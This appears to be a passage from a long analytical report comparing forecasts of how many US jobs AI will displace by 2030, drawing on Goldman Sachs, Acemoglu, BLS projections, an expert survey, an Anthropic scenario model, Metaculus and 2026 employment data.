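According to the current ratio in PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, each 1 percent productivity gain from technology raises the rate of job loss by 0.5 to 0.6 percent over the next two years. At that ratio, a 15 percent gain would displace 7.5 to 9 percent of workers, and Briggs uses the top of that range.

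The first version of the forecast, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), was lower. It put displacement at 6 to 7 percent of the US workforce, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions, or about 5 to 23 million people. The economists also calculated that 2.5 percent of jobs would be at risk if firms across the economy adopted the AI uses of mid-2025 and cut staff in proportion to the time saved.

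The estimate rose to 9 percent in June 2026 because Goldman stopped working from the number of people unemployed and began counting the workers who leave jobs. If one person a month in a town loses a job to software and each finds another after three months, twelve people lose their jobs in a year, but only three are unemployed at any one time. A forecaster who counts departures includes all twelve, but one who works backwards from unemployment has to guess how many short spells were missed.

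Goldman's estimate rose from 6–7 percent in March to 9 percent in June, but the assumed productivity gain stayed at 15 percent, so the increase does not mean that Goldman now expects better AI or faster adoption.

Briggs added another figure in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the bank expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3 percent, or about 5 million jobs that firms would otherwise have filled. Together these come to roughly 20 million positions. That would not leave 20 million people out of work, because many of the displaced would by then have found other jobs.

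Both numbers in the multiplication could be wrong. The ratio comes from technologies that mostly took over routine work, and AI may displace more people for the same productivity gain, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies" do. The 15 percent gain is an assumption about what AI will be able to do. If AI came close to Amodei's "general labor substitute", the gain would be much larger and the historical ratio would probably no longer apply.

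Goldman's prediction that displaced workers will find jobs also relies on history. Briggs told Goldman Sachs' podcast that technology created the positions behind about 85 percent of job growth over the past 80 years, and that creating jobs 5 percent faster would be more than enough to absorb the displaced. Five percent of the 30 million jobs created each year is 1.5 million, which is only just enough to absorb 15 million displaced workers over ten years. Even that assumes displacement is spread evenly and the new jobs suit the people who need them. Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, says in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that people displaced from office work may be poorly suited to the jobs most in demand, which include cleaning, home health care and electrical work.

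### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu, usually counted among the sceptics, told Goldman Sachs in July 2026 that he expected net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. With 163.6 million Americans employed, that is an upper limit of 3.3 to 6.5 million jobs.

He thinks the most vulnerable jobs are routine office work, such as customer service and back-office processing, which employ 8 or 9 million Americans. If all 3.3 million lost jobs came from this group, more than a third of its jobs would disappear, even though the national percentage would be low.

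His earlier paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), shows how he reaches small effects. It estimates that 19.9 percent of American tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI and assumes that 23 percent of those will be worth automating within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. The estimate now looks too low because the 23 percent came from a computer-vision study by Thompson's group that general models have since made outdated. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, the result would be about 10 percent. Both results are shares of tasks, not counts of lost jobs.

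Acemoglu's forecast is also less optimistic than it looks beside Goldman's. Briggs expects more people to lose their jobs, but expects new positions to absorb them all eventually. Acemoglu expects a smaller loss that new jobs will not make up for within five years. Over the next 10 to 15 years, he expects larger net losses unless companies invest more in AI that helps workers and less in AI that replaces them. The two economists disagree more about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones than about how many jobs AI will remove.

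### Why the official projections cannot show a loss to AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, projects that total US employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, a gain of 5.9 million or 3.5 percent. The previous year's edition projected a gain of 5.2 million between 2024 and 2034. The bureau's method could not have produced any other kind of answer, so these figures don't show that its statisticians examined AI and found no threat.

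The Bureau estimates how many people will be in the labour force in 2035 and assumes that nearly all of them will have work. If AI raised productivity at the same rate in every industry, the projection would show higher output but the same number of jobs. The Bureau also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. If progress were much faster, the method would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results", according to the Bureau's technical note.

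AI affects how the Bureau divides the total among occupations. Its staff adjust the projection for an occupation when they find convincing evidence of a lasting change, and most of these adjustments are in computing, the arts, business administration, sales and law. Partly because of AI, they expect office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, a fall of 4 percent and the largest of any group. They expect sales jobs to fall by 1.4 percent and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent. Programmers have the highest observed exposure to AI, but the Bureau projects growth in computing because it expects firms to need people to build and use the new tools.

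These adjustments weaken one piece of evidence for observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the Bureau projected slower growth for occupations where people already use AI more. Since the Bureau considers AI in its projections, part of that link may only reflect agreement between two groups of researchers about which jobs are exposed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives no figure for 2030 because it does not project the years from 2026 to 2034. It advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of the projected changes than to the exact numbers.

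### The forecasts on a common footing

| Forecast | Number | Where | Gross or net | Cause | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 92 million lost, 170 million created | World, formal jobs in surveyed roles | Gross | All trends | 2025–30 | Survey of large employers, scaled up |
| World Economic Forum, AI only | 9 million lost, 11 million created | Same | Gross | AI and information processing | 2025–30 | Same |
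| Forrester | 10.4 million lost (6.1%), half from generative AI | US | Gross | AI and other automation | 2025–30 | Scores for occupations |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 15 million displaced (up to 9%) | US | Gross | AI | About ten years | Productivity gain times historical ratio |
| McKinsey, 2017 | 400 million displaced, range near 0 to 800 million | World | Gross | All automation | To 2030 | Automatable activities times speed of adoption |
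| Acemoglu, 2026 | Loss below 2–4% | US | Net | AI | Five years | Personal judgement |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026 | 5.9 million more jobs | US | Net | All causes | 2025–35 | Labour-force projection that assumes full employment |

Goldman's forecast is most comparable to the generative AI half of Forrester's. Both count jobs lost in the United States without subtracting new ones, though Forrester's covers five years and Goldman's covers ten. Forrester's 5.2 million is about 1 million jobs a year, and Goldman's 15 million is 1.5 million a year. Forrester's total, which includes older automation, is 2.1 million a year, so its 6 percent means faster job losses than Goldman's 9 percent.

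The Forum's 9 million AI losses are about 0.8 percent of the 1.18 billion jobs it covers, far below either American forecast. Some of the gap is probably real, because many of the world's jobs are in farming, building and care, where AI can do less. Some of it reflects what large employers expected in 2024. Comparing Acemoglu's net figure with Goldman's gross one requires an assumption about how many displaced workers find new jobs. The Bureau's projection doesn't measure the size of AI's effect, so its 5.9 million and Goldman's 15 million could both be right.

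### How much of a ten-year forecast falls due by 2030

Goldman's forecast of 9 percent covers about ten years, so only part of that displacement would happen by 2030. If it happened at an even pace from the end of 2026, 6 million people, or 3.7 percent of employed Americans, would be displaced by then.

An even pace, however, would mean a sudden jump to 125,000 a month in January 2027. In mid-2026, Briggs estimated that AI was holding back job growth by only 10,000 to 15,000 a month. It is more plausible that displacement builds up as firms connect AI to their records and hand over more work. Suppose twice as many people are displaced in the second year as in the first, three times as many in the third, and so on up to ten times as many in the tenth. The ten-year total then divides into 55 equal portions of about 273,000 people. The first four years account for 10 of those portions, or 2.7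 million people, which is 1.7 percent of employed Americans.

On this path AI displaces about 23,000 people a month in 2027, not far above Briggs's estimate for 2026. Displacement reaches 1.1 million people a year in 2030 and 2.7 million in 2036. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, similarly said in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026) that the economy could lose a million or 2 million jobs a year, "maybe more". If displacement rises late, the 2030 figure would look reassuring even though most of the losses were still to come. By 2036 job creation would have to run 9 percent faster than today to absorb the displacement, instead of 5 percent.

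Displacement could also come early, since Goldman finds that automation layoffs cluster in recessions. In 2025, Briggs still expected 6 to 7 percent of workers to be displaced over 10 to 15 years. California Insider quoted him that year warning that the same displacement within one to three years would have a much larger effect, a boost of 2 to 2.5 percent.

Neither of the slower paths would bring unemployment close to Amodei's forecast. If AI displaced 6 million people by the end of 2030 and none of them found another job or stopped looking for one, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0 to about 7.5 percent. If it displaced 2.7 million, the rate would reach about 5.6 percent. Under Goldman's forecast, unemployment could reach 10 percent by then only if more than 10 million of the 15 million displaced workers lost their jobs in the first four years and stayed unemployed.

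## Expert surveys and scenario models for 2030

Goldman Sachs and Forrester each assume a single pace of AI progress, so a reader who expects faster progress cannot tell how much to raise their estimates. Two projects from 2026 let the pace vary. A survey asked economists and others what they would expect if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly, and an economic model from the Anthropic Institute calculates output, wages and unemployment in 2030 from assumptions about AI.

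### Forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Experts earned $100 an hour.

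Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not firms use it. A capability counts only if AI matches a professional's reliability at no greater cost.

- **Slow.** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and it resolves most customer complaints.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and a company could replace nearly all its customer service staff. Robots load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
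- **Rapid.** No freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper outperforms AI. Robots can do the full range of factory work.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table gives each group's median forecasts of the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Participation in 2030, overall forecast | Participation in 2030 if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
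|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 62% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 62.0% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

Economists' overall forecasts for 2030 were unremarkable, with growth of 2.5 percent a year and unemployment of 5 percent. Many reasoned that useful technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited an ageing population, trade wars, and limited supplies of energy and chips. People who work on AI were no more pessimistic about jobs in 2030 than economists.

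Even with rapid AI progress, the surveyed economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030, far below Amodei's forecast of 10–20 percent. But they expected more people to leave the labour force than to become unemployed. Their forecast for labour force participation is 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, equates each point to 2.76 million people, so the difference is about 6 million people. If all of them were still looking for work, unemployment would be about 9 percent.

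Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of about 10 million jobs by 2050 to AI, roughly half of the forecast fall in labour force participation from 62 percent in February 2026 to 55 percent. Economists expected participation to fall to 59.2 percent even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points come to about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down because the calculation is rough.

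The size of the fall also depends on how the researchers weighted the answers. Of the 4,866 experts they invited, 147 completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to senior and North American respondents. Without the weights, economists' median forecasts for rapid progress would have been 60 percent in 2030 and 58 percent in 2050.

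### Disagreement about jobs rather than about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists disagree about future employment mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this idea by asking each person for a low, middle and high forecast, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. They then estimated how much of the variance in the forecasts came from each of four sources. The table shows the result for economists' forecasts of participation in 2030.

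| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 85.2% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 11.6% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress | 3.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will progress | 0.2% |

By a rough calculation, economists' differing views on AI progress have little effect on their forecasts of labor force participation. Their median forecasts imply participation of about 61.3 percent in 2030 if progress is not rapid and 59.1 percent if it is. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If one economist chose 6.7 percent and another 20 percent, and both accepted the median forecasts, their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.3 percentage points. Raising the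 chance of rapid progress to 50 percent would lower the overall forecast by about 0.8 points, or 2.2 million people.

Economists given the same scenario may still picture different AI. For "rapid" progress, one might imagine AI that barely meets the description, while another imagines AI that met it years earlier. The survey counts the resulting gap in their job forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents described the scenarios in similar ways in their written explanations.

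A bigger problem for the 2030 forecasts is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the participation question is about the beginning of that year. By the forecast date, employers will have had two or three years to respond if AI reaches the rapid level in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, but no time if it does so in December 2030. The 2050 forecasts avoid this problem, and economists disagree much more about them. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 40 percent of the spread in their forecasts of participation in 2050.

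### Whether AI has overtaken the survey's scenarios

Part of the slow scenario already looks out of date. The strongest AI agents can often finish a day's worth of software work, which is about what the scenario projected for the end of 2030.

Agents have advanced furthest in software, but the scenarios also cover novels, holiday bookings, driving and household robots. A panel judging the world in 2030 could still choose "slow" or "moderate" if robots lagged, even if AI could do most work at a computer. Respondents who departed from the written scenarios usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The 14 percent chance of rapid progress is therefore probably too low for office work, which needs no robots.

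Experts had begun to revise their views before the survey ended. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts and forecasters gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. So far, faster AI progress has changed these experts' expectations of AI much more than their expectations of the labour market.

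### From affected tasks to lost work

The Anthropic Institute's model lets a reader change the economic assumptions as well as the pace of AI progress. Korinek and colleagues built three scenarios for the start of 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme. They begin with the share of American work that AI affects, measured by the wages paid for it, and multiply this by adoption, the share of that work for which people use AI. They then work out how much of this work AI automates and how many new tasks for people replace the automated ones.

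| Step | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does outright | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of all work automated | – | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
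| Share of all work that people lose, after new tasks | – | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |

The 14 percent in the first row is the average observed exposure of American occupations. Korinek and colleagues chose the mid-2026 adoption rate by judgement, setting it below the share of firms using AI because those firms use it for few tasks and only some of the time. The 2030 values are assumptions loosely guided by past research. For example, the assumption of one new task for every two automated roughly matches what happened in the United States from 1987 to 2017.

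The model's starting point may be too low. In surveys up to mid-2026, American workers reported spending up to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI, more than four times the model's 1.4 percent. That already exceeds the modest scenario's figure for 2030. The two measures differ, because some hours spent with AI produce little. But if the hours kept rising in a straight line, they would reach about 11 percent by the start of 2030, close to the substantial scenario's 12 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers try their own assumptions, notes that some economists who reviewed the model thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

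The gain in productivity on each task comes next. In the modest scenario, AI makes people or machines about 35 percent more productive on the work it touches. The figure is 57 percent in the substantial scenario, and in the extreme one productivity more than doubles. To find the gain for the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues use

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × gain per task

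The gain per task is expressed as a natural logarithm, so 57 percent becomes 0.45. Labour receives 60 percent of American income, so the gain in the substantial scenario is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Output grows by more than this because firms also invest in more computers and other equipment.

### What happens to displaced office workers

In the model, AI affects only office work. Workers who lose office jobs can look for another or move to work such as building, cooking or driving, where demand for workers grows as the economy gets richer. In the substantial scenario, people lose tasks equal to about 11 percent of office work, but office employment falls by only 3.9 percent because economic growth also raises demand for the office work that people still do.

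Changing to another kind of work takes time. In 2010–19, only about one in seven unemployed Americans who found a job moved between office work and other work. To match this, Korinek and colleagues assume that searching for a job in the other kind of work is 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own. They use 17 percent in the modest scenario, 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one, since a former manager may find it hard to become an electrician when many others are trying to. They also assume that growing industries advertise jobs faster in the more disruptive scenarios, which partly offsets the harder search.

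| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Office wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Office employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
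| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Applied to 102 million office workers, the extreme scenario means about 22 million fewer office jobs. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would be about 20 million people in today's labour force, about 14 million more than the model's normal level. The substantial scenario removes about 4 million office jobs but raises unemployment by less than one point, because most people who lose those jobs have moved to other work by 2030.

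Only the extreme scenario reaches the bottom of Amodei's range for unemployment. It requires that AI affect half of all American work, that people use it for 60 percent of that work, that AI do 90 percent of that portion without a person, and that no new office tasks appear. The share of work done with AI would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year from mid-2026. The hours that workers spend with AI have recently grown by about a third a year, although that figure excludes agents that work unattended.

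In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected workers to use generative AI in 24 percent of their hours in 2030, not far below the 30 percent of work in the model's extreme scenario. But they expected 6 percent unemployment, about half the model's figure. Part of the gap comes from people who stop looking for work. The model assumes nobody leaves the labour force because of AI, so it counts every displaced worker without a job as unemployed.

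How much of the damage appears as unemployment also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year office pay closes half of the gap between its current level and the level at which everyone would find work, though they acknowledge that economists disagree on this number. If pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, overall unemployment would be only 3.1 percent, but office wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, unemployment would be 15.2 percent and office wages about 3 percent higher. Unemployment in 2030 could therefore be low even if AI had substantially harmed office workers.

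The average wage is just as sensitive to how easily the economy can add computers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 9 percent lower than it would be without AI if capital is scarce, and 30 percent higher if capital is unlimited.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. They find that the three paths differ little until after 2027. One would therefore expect stable employment data in 2026 under all three scenarios, including the extreme one.

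The model is too optimistic because it leaves out recessions, the further job losses that follow when people who lose their jobs spend less, and rapid progress in robotics. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office work rise by a third because builders and cooks become scarce, and displaced office workers can take those jobs. Robots that could build and cook would remove many of these openings. The survey's rapid scenario includes such robots, and under it economists expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from about 13 percent of the labour force to 8 percent by 2050, while the share in business and analytical jobs stayed roughly level.

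The model also assumes, optimistically, that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, as when a displaced accountant becomes a plumber. The workers Goldman Sachs followed, by contrast, had lower earnings growth for a decade. The model also leaves out policy responses, such as retraining or income support, which could make the outcome better or worse than the one it calculates.

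According to Anthropic, some reviewers questioned the assumption that jobs exposed to AI will shrink at all. Others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of new ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues include any gains from AI improving itself in the productivity figures they assume for each task, rather than calculating those gains.

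Anthropic sells AI, but its researchers have published their equations and the value of every assumption, so other people can check the work and change the numbers. Outsiders cannot do this with Forrester's forecast.

### What Americans expect from AI by 2030

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults, which the polling company Morning Consult ran in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people would use AI at work, how often AI would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

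Twenty-four percent of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 52 percent expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for about 40 percent of what it could do. The median respondent also expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

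Survey respondents did not forecast the unemployment rate themselves. Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, and the median results were output 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2030. Both are close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of respondents gave answers that implied unemployment between about 4 and 6 percent. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions in full, and they use the substantial scenario's values for anything the survey did not ask about, such as the number of new tasks.

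The result also depends on how the survey measured what AI can do. Asked about their own jobs, the median office worker expected AI to be able to do tasks filling 27 percent of their working hours by 2030. The same group's answers about the eight listed tasks implied 71 percent. With the lower figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of all work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how easily AI could do their own work, or they may know about parts of it that the eight tasks leave out.

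### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website where people post forecasts and can see how accurate they were. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a median forecast that total US employment will be 1 percent higher in 2027, 0.5 percent lower in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035. A 0.5 percent fall from today's 163.6 million workers would be about 800,000 jobs.

Comparing forecasts with official projections is more informative than comparing them with current employment, because the number of jobs would probably grow without AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3.5 percent more jobs by 2035, or about 1.7 percent more by 2030 if growth were steady. The Metaculus forecast for 2030 is about 2 percentage points lower, a difference of 3 to 4 million jobs, which is similar to the low end of Acemoglu's estimate of net losses.

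Forecasters on the site expect the losses to fall mainly on exposed jobs. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that in the first round of forecasts, they expected employment to shrink by 17.2 percent by 2035 in the most exposed occupations and grow by 4.6 percent in the least exposed. According to Metaculus, the typical question had about 27 active forecasters in December 2026, so these numbers could change noticeably if a few people changed their minds.

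## What employment data show so far

Forecasts of job losses from AI by 2030 range from almost none to many millions, but they all start from a labour market that looked fairly calm in late 2026. AI may have displaced few people so far, or the data may be too coarse to show the losses.

### American totals in November 2026

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government took 78,000 jobs off its earlier counts for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

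Unemployment fell in large part because the labour force shrank, by 1 million people in a year according to Rainey. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million over the same period, so the number of people with work hardly changed. If those 1 million people were still looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 percent, no lower than in 2025.

It is not clear how many of that million really left. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates the population estimates in its household survey every January, so a comparison between two Novembers mixes real departures with a change in the estimate. The participation rate has barely moved since January 2026, so it is unlikely that many people gave up looking for work during the year. Some economists blame an ageing workforce and lower immigration. But a shortage of workers would normally push up pay, and hourly pay rose only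 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021 and less than inflation. Employers' demand for workers has probably weakened too, and AI is only one possible reason.

Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10–20 percent unemployment runs until May 2030. To reach even 10 percent by then, the unemployment rate would have to rise by about 1.7 points a year from now on. Over the past year, it fell by half a point. Stable unemployment before the deadline can't refute the forecast, but each month without an increase means the rate would have to rise faster to reach 10 percent in time.

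### Jobs in office-heavy industries

Professional and business services, information, and finance and insurance all employ many office workers. The table shows payroll jobs in these sectors and some of their industries, from the Bureau's October 2026 release.

| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries except farming | 158.41 million | 159.29 million | +0.6% |
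| **Professional and business services** | 22.34 million | 22.60 million | +1.2% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1.86 million | 1.91 million | +2.5% |
| Legal services | 1.23 million | 1.25 million | +1.9% |
| Computer systems design | 2.38 million | 2.35 million | −1.1% |
| Business support, including call centres | 643,000 | 622,000 | −3.3% |
| **Information** | 2.85 million | 2.73 million | −4.2% |
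| **Finance and insurance** | 6.74 million | 6.64 million | −1.4% |
| Insurance | 3.01 million | 2.92 million | −3.0% |

Together the three sectors gained 53,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent, while health care and social assistance gained 519,000. Office-heavy industries have therefore almost stopped growing but have not collapsed. Even the small gain overstates office hiring, because temporary help agencies, which are counted in these sectors, added 74,000 jobs, and many of their workers go to warehouses and factories.

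Employment has fallen in some industries whose work AI does well, including call centres, insurance and computer services. Insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row by November. But law firms and consultancies added staff, and accounting and payroll firms kept almost the same number, although much of their work is also exposed to AI. In the information sector, telecommunications and the film and music industries account for nearly half of the 119,000 jobs lost, and chatbots are not the obvious explanation for those losses.

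Industries are also a rough stand-in for occupations, since hospitals employ billing clerks and insurers employ security guards. In October 2026 the unemployment rate for management, professional, sales and office occupations combined was about 2.7 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for all workers before seasonal adjustment. These rates cannot be compared with those for October 2025 because a federal government shutdown stopped the survey that month. The Bureau also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the roughly 770,000 who were looking for their first job, including new graduates, are not counted under any occupation.

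### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

Total employment could stay steady even if the mix of occupations changed greatly, with AI removing some kinds of job while other kinds appear. The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for such a shift by measuring how fast the mix changes. Its director, Martha Gimbel, and three colleagues published their first results on 1 October 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

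Suppose 100 workers include 10 clerks, 20 programmers and 70 people in other jobs, and a few years later the numbers are 7, 21 and 72. The occupational mix has changed by 3 percent, because three people would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. Total employment is the same in both years.

The Budget Lab compared how quickly the mix of jobs changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how quickly it changed in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but the faster change had begun before it, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

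In its latest update, from 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). By then, ChatGPT had been out for almost four years, and large firms had spent a year expanding their use of agents.

This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused an upheaval across the whole economy, but weaker evidence about small groups. The researchers say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one, and they accept that AI may already be hurting people early in their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a 19 percent employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

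Computers changed the mix of occupations slowly at first, yet the United States had about a third fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980. An ordinary pace of change in the first four years of AI use is therefore weak evidence about the next four. The Budget Lab's researchers think the bigger risk will come when firms rebuild whole workflows around AI. In the Anthropic data they used, 77 percent of the tasks that businesses sent to Claude through their own software were automation, while in about half of ordinary chats, people were getting help with their work.

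### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory tested whether unemployment has risen more in occupations where people already use AI heavily. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with workers in unexposed jobs. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026) notes that the most exposed workers are more likely to be older, female, educated and well paid. Educated workers already have lower unemployment, so the useful measure is how much the gap between the two groups has changed since ChatGPT appeared. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

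Meng and Chen used the government's household survey to recalculate the change in the unemployment gap between the workers most exposed to AI and other workers. From November 2022 to January 2026, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by 0.21 percentage points relative to the others, with a margin of error from −0.15 to +0.58. The same calculation for November 2015 to January 2019, before chatbots could have affected employment, gives a larger rise of 0.31 points.

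Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that their test could detect a change of about one percentage point in the unemployment gap. For a quarter of employed Americans, or about 41 million people, that means about 400,000 more people out of work at any moment. If displaced workers take four to five months to find a job, the average for unemployed people in the 2010s, AI would have to displace about 90,000 people every month to keep that many unemployed. AI could therefore displace about a million office workers a year without the test clearly detecting it, as long as they found new work at the usual speed.

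McCrory updated the test in July 2026 with newer data and again found that unemployment among the most exposed workers had not risen relative to that of other workers. According to Lichtenberg, he attributed this partly to AI's uneven abilities, since there is no job in the O*NET database for which Claude handles every task. He also forecast that AI would not have noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027. This is easier to check than Amodei's forecast because it has a specific date.

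The result contradicts the idea that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale. Lichtenberg presents it as a rebuttal of Amodei, but Amodei did not make that claim. The result also counts against forecasts in which displacement builds up steadily from 2025, because some sign of that should be visible by now.

Two other American studies also found little effect on unemployment. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) used a version of difference-in-differences to compare highly exposed occupations with others, chosen and weighted so that the two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. They found that earnings rose in the highly exposed occupations and unemployment changed little. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compared occupations with similar workforces over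 three years. Those whose exposure to AI had grown more showed no significant change in employment or unemployment, but their average weekly hours rose by 12 minutes and their average hourly pay by about 2 percent.

The second study attributes the rise in these workers' average pay to changes in who holds the jobs and how many work part time. Suppose an office has four people earning $40 an hour and one junior earning $25. If the junior leaves, average pay rises from $37 to $40 although nobody has had a raise. Rising average earnings in exposed occupations could therefore partly reflect firms employing fewer beginners.

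### Earnings and hours in Denmark

American studies mostly rely on household surveys, which are noisy for small groups. Denmark has better records because the state links each worker's employer, pay and hours. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched these records to two surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, that asked people whether they used AI chatbots. The study covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence.

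Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. The result is useful because they observed which workers and workplaces had adopted AI, whereas most American studies infer adoption from job titles. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so employment law is unlikely to have hidden an effect.

People in the study reported that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. Savings that small would let a firm cut only about one job in 33. The records also predate the agents that became common in 2025 and 2026, so they are much weaker evidence about AI that works alone than about chatbots that help people.

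Evidence for the euro area is less direct. EconoTimes reports that Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, sees AI spending supporting growth but its effects on productivity as uncertain. Large-scale displacement without a fall in output would raise productivity sharply, so the uncertainty suggests that it had not happened there by 2026, but does not rule out smaller job losses.

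### How much displacement the studies leave possible

A null result (a finding of no clear effect) can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen (November 2026) calculated how much displacement could have occurred despite the American null results.

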